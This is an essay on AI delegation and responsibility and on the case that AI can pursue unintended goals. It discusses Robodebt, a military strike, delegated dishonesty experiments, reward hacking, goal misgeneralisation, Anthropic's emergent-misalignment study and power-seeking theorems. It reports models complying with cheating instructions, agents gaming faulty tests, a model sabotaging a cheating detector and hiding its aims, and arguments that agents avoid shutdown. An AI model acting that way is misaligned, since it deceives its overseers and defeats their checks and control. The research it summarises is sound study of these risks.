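In the mid-1960s Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's words into questions. If a user typed that her mother took care of her, the program might ask who else in her family did. ELIZA understood nothing, yet Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Some psychiatrists proposed treating patients with programs of this kind.

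The proposal appalled Weizenbaum. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", had asked what judges know that people could not tell a computer, and answered "nothing". Weizenbaum was willing to suppose that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some would be correct. His main objection was that they would reach them "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". A judge who sends a young burglar to prison has been young and knows what it is to lose a year, while a program might arrive at the same sentence without that experience. Weizenbaum concluded that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom".

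McCarthy replied in his review *An Unreasonable Book* (1976) that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people. This objection is strong, because if a program sentenced people more fairly than judges do, many defendants would prefer it. Weizenbaum has to say that a defendant is owed something besides the right number of months, perhaps a decision by someone who can understand what the sentence means and answer for it. That is plausible for prison sentences but much less so for reading an X-ray, where the patient mostly wants the right answer. So the argument supports limits on delegating some decisions, and people will disagree about which ones. Axios reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (November 2026) that AI executives were still arguing over where the limit lies.

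Weizenbaum also worried about programs that had grown too large for anyone to understand. Teams of programmers had patched them for years, and organisations still relied on them because they had no other way to do the work. He noticed that such machines were useful to people who wanted to avoid blame. For example, during the secret American bombing of Cambodia, people programmed computers at the Pentagon to turn accurate reports of air strikes into false ones for officials to read. When the deception came out, an admiral regretted that the military had become "slaves to these damned computers".

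### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, developed the most influential recent version of this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies without becoming agents that determined their own future.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power, their term for its ability to change the world around it. They put more weight on controlling what a model can affect than on getting its goals right. Many of their methods come from older branches of engineering. A company can audit and monitor a system, install a circuit breaker that halts it when something looks wrong, or apply the principle of least privilege, which means giving it only the access its task requires. In the benefits office, an agent limited in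 this way could read files and draft letters but would have no means of sending them.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people will adopt AI most slowly where mistakes do serious harm. Inventing a method, building useful products from it and getting people to adopt them are separate processes. In high-risk fields, they expect adoption to lag decades behind capability, because hospitals and courts have to change their rules and habits. If so, people will usually discover a system's faults while it is doing minor work. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to the well-known story of a machine that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to get the materials. They argue that a system that misread its orders so badly would have failed at many smaller tasks before anybody gave it that much power.

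That reply is good if the fault shows up in smaller tasks, but weaker if a system behaves well in minor tasks and differently in major ones, or if it can obtain access that nobody meant to give it.

*ai is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The criticism is fair, since something unprecedented can also start slowly. But the advice about limiting power doesn't depend on whether AI is called normal, and the reply says that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, though for other reasons.

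In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which explains that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Powerful technologies such as cars and social media often have social effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, because the effects come from how people and machines interact. This concession is important because it means that a careful person may grant a permission that looks harmless and still regret it. Two months later Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and others, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes superhuman machines escaping control within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment remains unsolved and that people should not put AI in charge of critical systems. They disagree about how dangerous AI will become, but much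 less about what authority people should withhold from it for now.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, the harms that deserve most attention include entrenched discrimination, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. People and organisations cause these harms by using AI in their own interests, amplifying existing problems. Their essay leaves out military AI, where secrecy and rivalry may weaken the constraints that usually slow adoption. This is a large omission, because armed forces use AI for some of its most dangerous tasks.

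### How an obedient system does harm

A system can do exactly what people told it to and still do more damage than a person in the same job. One reason is that it repeats the same mistake. Suppose an office decides 100,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses 1% of them. If the decisions are made by several hundred caseworkers who get tired at different times, the 1,000 victims will have little in common, and most of those who apply again will succeed. If one program makes all the decisions, the victims will tend to resemble each other, and anyone who applies again with the same file will probably get the same answer. However, once somebody has found the fault, it is easier to correct one program than the habits of several hundred people.

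Another reason is that people can give a machine authority without anyone taking responsibility for its decisions. The caseworker followed the recommendation, the manager bought a product that others had approved, and the supplier says the office chose the settings. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, call this an "accountability sink", in which many people share the responsibility but nobody holds it. Yacobi (2025), in *Moral Limits in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, connects it with the philosopher Hannah Arendt's account of people who take part in great wrongs because they have stopped thinking about what they are doing. A machine makes this easier because it seems to have done the thinking already. Yacobi adds that a harm becomes difficult to correct when nobody takes responsibility for it. As a result, the next claimant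 suffers the same harm.

Even an obedient AI can do harm, because it can replace people who might have refused an order. On the night of 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, the officer in charge of a crossing in the Berlin Wall, opened the gate to a growing crowd without orders. A gate controlled by software would have stayed shut until someone with the right password changed the instruction. Anyone planning something wicked on a large scale has always needed many people to cooperate, and some of them were likely to stall or tell a journalist.

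But it is easy to exaggerate how often people refuse. In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known obedience experiment, 26 of 40 participants kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the highest level, because an experimenter in a grey coat told them to. Researchers therefore need to measure the difference between how often people and machines refuse.

### Delegation and dishonesty

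*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments, most of which used a simple game. A participant rolls a die ten times and reports each number, earning one cent for a one, two cents for a two and so on up to six. Nobody else sees the die, so anyone can cheat. The stakes are tiny, but earlier research found that behaviour in the game predicts real dishonesty, such as dodging fares on public transport.

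In the first experiment, 597 people either reported their own rolls or had a machine report for them. Some of those who delegated wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows a two, report a six". Others chose a set of example reports for the machine to learn from, and the rest turned a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people chose whether to delegate, and the results were very similar.

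| How people reported | Fully honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They wrote explicit rules for the machine | about 75% |
| They chose examples for it to learn from | about 50% |
| They set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues attribute the pattern to most people's dislike of seeing themselves as cheats. Someone who writes a rule that turns twos into sixes can't avoid knowing that they are cheating, whereas someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the machine and avoid thinking about them. The figure for the dial probably overstates the effect somewhat, because only the setting at the end of the scale counted as honest. A participant who chose one of the five middle settings as a compromise counted as a partial cheat. But honesty also fell by about 20 points among people who wrote explicit rules, which the researchers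 had not expected and the design of the dial cannot explain.

In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The machines were language models, first GPT-4 and later GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By the writers' own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked humans.

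Human and machine agents both nearly always obeyed an instruction to be honest, but they differed sharply when told to cheat as much as possible. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports that 93% of the machines complied, compared with 42% of the people. The people who refused did so even though they would have earned money by complying. A further study replaced the dice with a tax return, so that cheating took money from a common purpose. Both groups followed fully dishonest instructions less often there, but machines still did so more than people (61% compared with 26%).

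The researchers then tried adding warnings to the models' instructions, which reduced cheating but usually didn't eliminate it. The most effective warning was a strongly worded ban on the particular kind of cheating, placed next to the user's own request. This is the hardest method to apply widely, because someone has to think of each kind of cheating in advance. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often, so the compliance rates are a less reliable guide to the present than the results about people.

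These experiments are among the best evidence for the claim that people are the danger. Every dishonest report began with a person who wanted more money, and none required a machine with its own goals. But the experiments also pose a problem for anyone who hopes AI will remain a pure tool. The human agents did less harm because many had scruples and acted on them. To get the same protection from a machine, developers would have to train it to refuse some of its users' orders, as OpenAI's Model Spec already requires in some cases.

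### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in welfare. The scheme compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the income welfare recipients declared each fortnight. If the figures didn't seem to match and the recipient couldn't produce old payslips, the scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year's 26 fortnights.

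A cook might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim unemployment benefit for the other half, declaring everything correctly. The scheme would average the year's A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, treat the cook as having earned that much in each of the 13 fortnights without work, and demand some of the benefit back.

Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand. At its height the automated scheme started about 20,000 a week, and it left recipients to prove that they owed nothing. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its witnesses included two mothers whose sons had killed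 themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

The averaging was ordinary arithmetic, and the computer did it correctly. Nobody had trained the computer, and it had acquired no tendencies. Officials could have foreseen the problem, because government lawyers advised in 2014 that such a scheme would be unlawful without new legislation. Robodebt fits the case about authority almost perfectly, because people gave a machine a power they should have kept, and they kept defending the scheme long after recipients began to complain.

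Robodebt can't settle whether more advanced systems have unwanted goals. Giving a calculator too much authority can ruin lives, but that doesn't make a trained system less likely to bring further problems of its own.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children.

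Why it happened is still in dispute. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) described press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir replied that there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (June 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

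Even if Palantir is right about its software, the concern about authority remains. If the intelligence was out of date, a program could have processed it correctly and still recommended a school as a target. It also matters how much time anyone had to examine the target. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people were working at once, so we can infer little from that rate about the time spent on Minab. If someone spent an hour on the target and had a recent photograph of the playground, the software would matter much less to the explanation.

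None of the published explanations for the Minab strike involves a machine pursuing its own goal. But it is too early to treat the strike as proof that delegating to AI kills children. Armies bombed schools by mistake long before they had language models, and until the Pentagon publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say whether this strike would have gone ahead without Maven.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

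The American military also nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East during the war, according to a CNN report of 18 September 2026. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) describes an AI-assisted intelligence report that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but an analyst had misidentified the cargo. Officials found the mistake shortly before the operation was due to begin, according to Mehta's *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error* (2026).

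CNN's account comes from four anonymous sources, and it is unclear how much of the error came from the AI. Schuler's (2026) headline, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, attributes the error to AI, while The Straits Times' headline refers only to intelligence linked to AI. The software may have produced the false claim about the cargo, or it may have written a fluent report based on an analyst's mistake.

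In either case, the AI had no authority over any ship. It helped to write a document, which people then read and acted on, and this nearly caused a confrontation between two nuclear powers. An armed force could forbid AI from giving orders and still act on what AI had written, especially since people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it. A rule about authority would therefore have to cover the reports people rely on as well as the decisions they hand over. Still, someone caught the mistake, which would have been less likely if the report had gone straight to a system that could launch the operation.

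### The responsibility gap

Plenty of people were to blame in the Australian case, but some philosophers think that when machines learn, sometimes nobody will be responsible for the harm they do. Andreas Matthias, who took the side of thinking machines in the debate with Luka Zurkic, named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they can control it and know enough about how it will behave. The operator or manufacturer of an ordinary machine usually meets both conditions. But a machine that learns changes its behaviour in response to what it encounters, and its makers cannot predict all the changes, so they lose some control that no one else gains. Matthias concluded that societies must either stop using such machines or accept that nobody will be responsible for some of the harm they do.

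Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Sparrow argues that it would be unfair to blame the programmers if they had warned that the aircraft might choose targets in unexpected ways. It would also be unfair to blame the commander, who sent the aircraft out but did not choose this target and could not have predicted it. The aircraft cannot meaningfully be blamed, because nobody can punish it. Yet the ethics of war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for the people it kills. Sparrow concludes that it would be wrong to use such weapons.

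Sparrow may be too quick to excuse the commander. A man who lets a savage dog loose in a playground is to blame when it bites a child, even though he couldn't have predicted which one. Likewise, a commander who launches a weapon he has been told is unpredictable is gambling with other people's lives. This reply leaves a gap in responsibility only for harm of a kind that no competent person had reason to expect. How common such harm will be depends on how well people can foresee what training produces.

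The argument for a responsibility gap also conflicts with the design premise, because if people had chosen everything a machine does, there would always be somebody to hold responsible. Anyone who cites such gaps as a reason not to delegate has therefore already accepted much of the other side's case about unintended behaviour.

### Liability without blame

The law can make someone pay for a harm without settling who deserves the blame, as when an employer has to pay for an employee's mistake.

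In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal applied familiar rules to a chatbot. The chatbot, on Air Canada's website, told Jake Moffatt, who needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death, to book at the normal price and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after the flight. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

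The tribunal held the airline liable because it owed its customers reasonable care over what its website told them and had not taken it. The tribunal did not have to find out why the chatbot gave the wrong answer or whether anyone could have predicted it. The decision concerned a small sum and does not bind other courts, but the approach seems sensible, and it puts the cost on whoever is best placed to prevent a repeat. Legislators are moving the same way. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product, so people injured by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless.

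Liability can compensate a passenger and give the airline a reason to test its chatbot, but it doesn't do everything Matthias and Sparrow wanted from responsibility, because it doesn't identify anyone who did wrong. It also requires a court that will hear the claim. A parent in Minab has no realistic way to sue the American armed forces, because American law excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. In Australia, welfare recipients got their money back only after years of complaints and litigation. So the law is best at closing the responsibility gap where the harm is modest and the victim is a customer.

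Saeri and colleagues found a good deal of agreement about who ought to carry the responsibility when they asked 272 experts on AI risk to rate how responsible different groups are for dealing with 24 risks. For nearly all of the risks, the experts gave the highest ratings to the developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They thought that users and the wider public were the most exposed to harm but had at most moderate responsibility for preventing it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, calls this mismatch "a responsibility gap" too, but it is not one in Matthias's sense, because the experts readily identified who should act.

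A few experts dissented. One compared a general-purpose model to a knife and argued that if people blamed manufacturers for stabbings, the manufacturers would sell only blunt knives. This comparison is close to seeing AI as a neutral instrument. Most of the panel thought a model's designers have more influence over what happens than the comparison suggests.

### Is authority the primary danger?

The cases above cannot show that authority is the primary danger, because writers on the subject choose them to illustrate what misplaced authority does. Supporting that claim requires comparing this danger with others. The study by Saeri and colleagues allows a rough comparison, because two of its 24 risks roughly match the two sides of the dispute. "Loss of human agency" covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control. "AI misalignment" covers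 systems that act against human goals or values, especially those of their designers or users.

The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk in their own field, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. The experts did this for two scenarios, one in which governments and companies carry on as they are and one in which they take practical, affordable precautions.

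The experts put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment at 9% with precautions, eight points lower than without them. The corresponding figure for loss of human agency is between 5% and 10%. Neither risk was among the five with the highest average severity. These estimates don't justify calling either delegation or misalignment the primary danger and the other a distraction.

These numbers are uncertain, however. The experts specialised in AI risk but had no forecasting record, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Because the experts rated only risks they knew about, the 125 who claimed expertise in misalignment were not quite the same people as the 127 who claimed it in human agency, and each group may have thought its own subject especially serious. The severity scale may also give too much weight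 to sudden disasters. Overreliance on AI ranked only twentieth by severity, but eighth when the whole panel picked the three risks that worried them most. People who rely too heavily on AI may lose something important without anyone dying or losing much money.

The experts' comments also suggest that the two risks are hard to separate. One expert feared that millions of interacting AI agents would behave in ways nobody intended, and that people would by then depend on them too much to switch them off. Humans would lose agency, partly because of behaviour no one had chosen. Another expert denied that AI has goals of its own and attributed the harm to "human values imprinted into the model", which is nearly the design premise.

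The study gives more support to the broader claim that people are the source of the danger than to the narrower claim about authority. Without new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks, which the study defines as people deliberately using AI to cause harm, at 21%, and from the concentration of power at 18%. Their figure for misalignment was only slightly lower, at about 17%. But these dangers need a different remedy from the one Weizenbaum proposed. Someone who uses AI to write malicious software has not handed over any decision, so a rule that keeps important decisions in human hands would not stop them.

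## The case that AI can pursue goals nobody intended

People who worry about unintended goals usually agree with the tool view that nothing built into AI inclines it towards good goals, but they draw the opposite conclusion. If they are right, greater capability only makes an AI better at pursuing whatever goals its training gave it, which may not be the ones its developers intended.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, which a person can use to run a hospice or to commit pension fraud. Some philosophers reply that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without caring about it, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would develop good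 values by reasoning. They may be right that moral understanding brings moral concern, but a machine could be excellent at planning without that understanding.

The thesis is only about what is possible. To show that there is a danger, its proponents also have to show that training can produce goals nobody intended, and that many such goals would lead a capable system to cause harm.

### A warning from 1960

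In 1950, Norbert Wiener feared that machines would help a few people control the rest. He added a different worry in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), where he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. His evidence was a program that learned to play checkers. It scored each possible move by adding up weighted features of the position, such as the number of pieces and how freely they could move. From time to time, it worked out which weights best matched the games it had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat its programmer, who had chosen the features but not the weights.

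Wiener thought such machines could do harm by pursuing a goal too literally, and too fast for anyone to stop them. A bottle factory run only to maximize output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that learns to fight from war games could lose the country while winning on points, if the rules leave out something the country cares about. Wiener compared these cases to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. He wrote that people who cannot intervene in time had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

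Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written a famous checkers program, published a refutation in the same journal a few months later. He insisted that a machine has no will and that "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions it seemed to have were the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that it derived from them by the programmer's rules. This is still one of the best short statements of the tool view, and it was nearly right about Samuel's program, because a person had chosen its aim and features. But a person can choose an aim without foreseeing the subsidiary intentions that follow from it.

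Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, made those subsidiary intentions central to the argument. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that a system with a harmless goal can still be harmful. He described several "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". A talk published by Self-Aware Systems (2009) gives the example of a robot that plays chess. Unless its designers are very careful, the robot will resist being turned off, because it cannot win at chess while it is off.

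The computer scientist Stuart Russell brought the argument to a wide audience in *Human Compatible* (2019). He blamed the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective and judging it by how well it achieves that objective, because the machine then ignores anything the objective leaves out. In one of his examples, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives everyone tumours because that is the quickest way to test its drugs.

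### Scoring well by cheating

Russell's cancer machine is imaginary, but researchers have seen the same kind of specification gaming on a small scale. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a simulated gardener that was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

A little arithmetic shows how this happens. Suppose developers are training a model to write programs and give it one point whenever a program passes a set of tests. Honest work passes 60% of the time. A shortcut, such as recognising the tests and printing the expected answers, passes 95% of the time. Honest work therefore earns 0.60 points on average and the shortcut earns 0.95, less any penalty for getting caught. If *d* is the chance of detection and *p* is the penalty, the shortcut pays better unless

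*d* × *p* > 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

A check that catches half the shortcuts needs a penalty of more than 0.7 points, while a check that catches one in a hundred needs a penalty of more than 35. The threshold also depends on how hard the task is. It falls to 0.05 if honest work passes 90% of the time and rises to 0.85 if honest work passes only 10% of the time. Cheating therefore has the largest advantage on hard tasks, which are the ones people most want help with.

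If the model uses the shortcut in one attempt out of a hundred and nobody detects it, the average reward is 0.6035. A typical training method makes whatever the model did more likely if it scored above the average and less likely if it scored below. The shortcut scores 0.3465 above the average and honest work scores 0.0035 below it, so the shortcut becomes more common with each round. This can happen without the model wanting points or knowing that they exist. The researcher Alexander Turner stresses on the website turntrout that reward is a way to adjust the model, and that it is a mistake to assume the finished system seeks it.

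Training cannot reinforce a shortcut that the model never tries, so a weak model may stay honest only because it never finds one. Penalizing shortcuts can also backfire, because the penalty applies only to those that somebody detects, while well-hidden ones still earn as much reward as before.

Telling a model not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the faulty test, or it could report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy the faulty test, but 7% of agents working alone did so anyway. In teams, 33% did so in the first round. They could not have been copying one another, because the shared record of teammates' work was still empty. The difference came from a sentence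 in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When agents working alone received that sentence and an empty record, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

A person wrote the sentence, as someone who holds the tool view can fairly say, but it was an ordinary description of how the work would be judged, and it left the ban in place. A manager could write it without suspecting that it would have this effect.

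### The right reward and the wrong goal

A model can also learn the wrong goal when the reward is exactly right. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left of each level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent became good at getting there. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

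Getting the coin and getting to the right had fitted the training equally well, and the agent had learned the easier goal. Langosco and colleagues use the term goal misgeneralisation only for cases like this, where an agent scores badly in a new setting but still seems to pursue some goal skilfully. An agent that fell into the lava would have lost its skill, which is usually less worrying because an incompetent system can do only limited damage.

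A later study checked that the agent was not seeking the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the coin in 59% of the test levels, while a baseline agent picked it up in 55.5%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive, since a player who runs through a level will often bump into the coin by accident.

Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the same failure. They trained one agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It usually went for the gem, so it had learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape. Another agent was rewarded only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agent tended to collect every key before opening the remaining chests, because it had come to treat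 collecting keys as a goal in itself.

The benefits office could have the same problem even after fixing its reward. Suppose an expert panel now decides every training case correctly, and the agent earns reward only for matching the panel. If nearly all the valid claims in the training files include a hospital letter, the agent may learn to look for hospital letters. In a rural district where family doctors write the letters, it would then keep asking sick people, perhaps very efficiently, for hospital letters they do not have.

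Thorstad, a philosopher, replies that such failures come mostly from very simple systems. He argues that a model that has read a large part of human writing is much less likely to confuse keys with chests, and that wider experience should leave it with fewer wrong goals to learn. The experiments partly support this. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, an agent that had seen coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level could find them anywhere. Varied training helped less in the maze, where an agent that had learned to head for one corner kept doing so until the cheese had appeared over quite a large area.

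But variety helps only if the training includes situations in which the intended goal and the wrong one lead to different behavior. Developers can include such situations deliberately if they have thought of the wrong goal, or broad data may happen to contain them. It is especially hard to reproduce in training a situation in which a system really does have great authority and nobody can take it back. This weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a dangerous system would first have failed at smaller tasks, because a system with the wrong goal can still succeed at those tasks, as the CoinRun agent did on every level that resembled its training.

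### When cheating spreads

In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that a model which learned to cheat at programming also learned worse behavior. They started with a model that had been through only the first stage of training and gave it extra documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to make the program stop early and send the signal for success, so that every test seemed to have passed. They then used rewards to train the model on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, choosing tasks where the tricks would work.

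The model learned the tricks, as the researchers expected. At about the same time, its scores for other kinds of misconduct rose, although nobody had trained it to misbehave in those ways. When the researchers asked it to help build a detector for cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, its written reasoning showed it hiding harmful aims behind a reassuring answer about half the time. Ordinary training in good conduct made it behave well in conversation, but the misconduct continued when it worked as an agent.

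One of the most effective remedies was simply to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. The likely explanation is that, in the text the model first learned from, people who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways too, so a model that breaks rules comes to resemble them. Permission would weaken this effect because the cheating no longer breaks a rule.

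OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives some support to this explanation. The researchers trained two models to cheat on programming tasks, and both became more deceptive on most of the tests. In GPT-4o, one of the two, the training also strengthened an internal pattern that the researchers associate with toxic characters. Yet both models scored 0% on the study's main measure of misalignment, so the misconduct spread much less than in Anthropic's experiment.

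The Anthropic result shows what can happen but shows little about how often it does, because the researchers supplied the tricks and picked tasks with exploitable flaws, which a developer would normally try to avoid. Still, it is some of the clearest evidence against the design premise. People chose the documents, the tasks and the reward, but nobody chose the sabotage, which would be hard to predict from those choices. The remedy changed what the cheating meant and left the reward the same, so someone who checked only the reward would have missed the difference between the safer model and the more dangerous one.

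### Why most goals favour staying on

Bostrom argued that many different goals would lead a capable system to do similar things, such as avoiding being switched off. He called this the instrumental convergence thesis.

Suppose switching a system off leads to one outcome, while leaving it on lets it bring about any one of three others, say a full warehouse, a proved theorem or a tidy garden. The system's goal is a ranking of these four outcomes, drawn at random. "Off" comes first in six of the 24 possible rankings. In the other 18, or three quarters, the system can get its top-ranked outcome only by staying on.

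Swapping outcomes also shows that three quarters of the rankings favour staying on. Any ranking that puts "off" first becomes one that favours staying on if "off" trades places with the warehouse, the theorem or the garden. No two swaps give the same result, so three rankings favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. With nine outcomes besides "off" instead of three, the share would rise to nine tenths, even though none of these goals includes a wish to survive.

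Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem. They had in mind critics such as LeCun and Zador, who held that people fear power-seeking machines because they imagine machines to be like themselves. By the power of a state, Turner and colleagues mean roughly how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

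Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for already being there, which the agent can't change. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent that is permanently switched off gets the reward of a single state, which averages 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states picks the one with the higher reward, which averages 2/3, so its greater power comes only from having more options.

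The theorem says that agents tend to avoid shutdown for most rewards, but it depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent follows the best possible plan for its reward.
- The agent cares about its average reward over an endless future. The result about shutdown does not cover an agent that cares only about the next moment.
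- Shutdown is a state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives it other places to settle.
- "Most rewards" means most of the ways of reshuffling the same rewards among the states, with every reshuffling counted equally.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed that the tendency to seek power also appears in decision-makers that plan imperfectly, provided that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. In their example from the game Pac-Man, the player dies by going left and can reach a cherry or an apple by going right. For each way of assigning values that makes death the best outcome, two others make one of the fruits the best. The result would not apply to a player that went left whatever its settings, but nobody could direct such a player to do anything useful.

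### Trained systems are not random

The argument depends most on the assumption that every reshuffling counts equally, which is also the hardest to defend because developers do not choose goals at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but added that it might be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also said that they did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take it away from others.

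Turner has since become one of the sharpest critics of this way of arguing. On the turntrout site, Turner claims to be "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", having written two papers of them, and names the two theorems. Turner illustrates the problem with a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Such networks learn to add because training strongly favours some functions over others, even though almost every function that fits the 992 examples gets nearly all the rest of the 100 million possible sums wrong. Someone who only counted functions would predict that the network had learned nothing useful. A count of possible goals is therefore a poor guide to the goals that training will produce.

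Thorstad illustrates the same objection with people. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead, but adding more crimes to that list doesn't make the helper any more likely to commit one. Thorstad also imagines designers replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep and which it can never leave. If the network is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. Unless this is a remarkably easy way to make AI safe, we can't learn much about what an agent will do by counting states.

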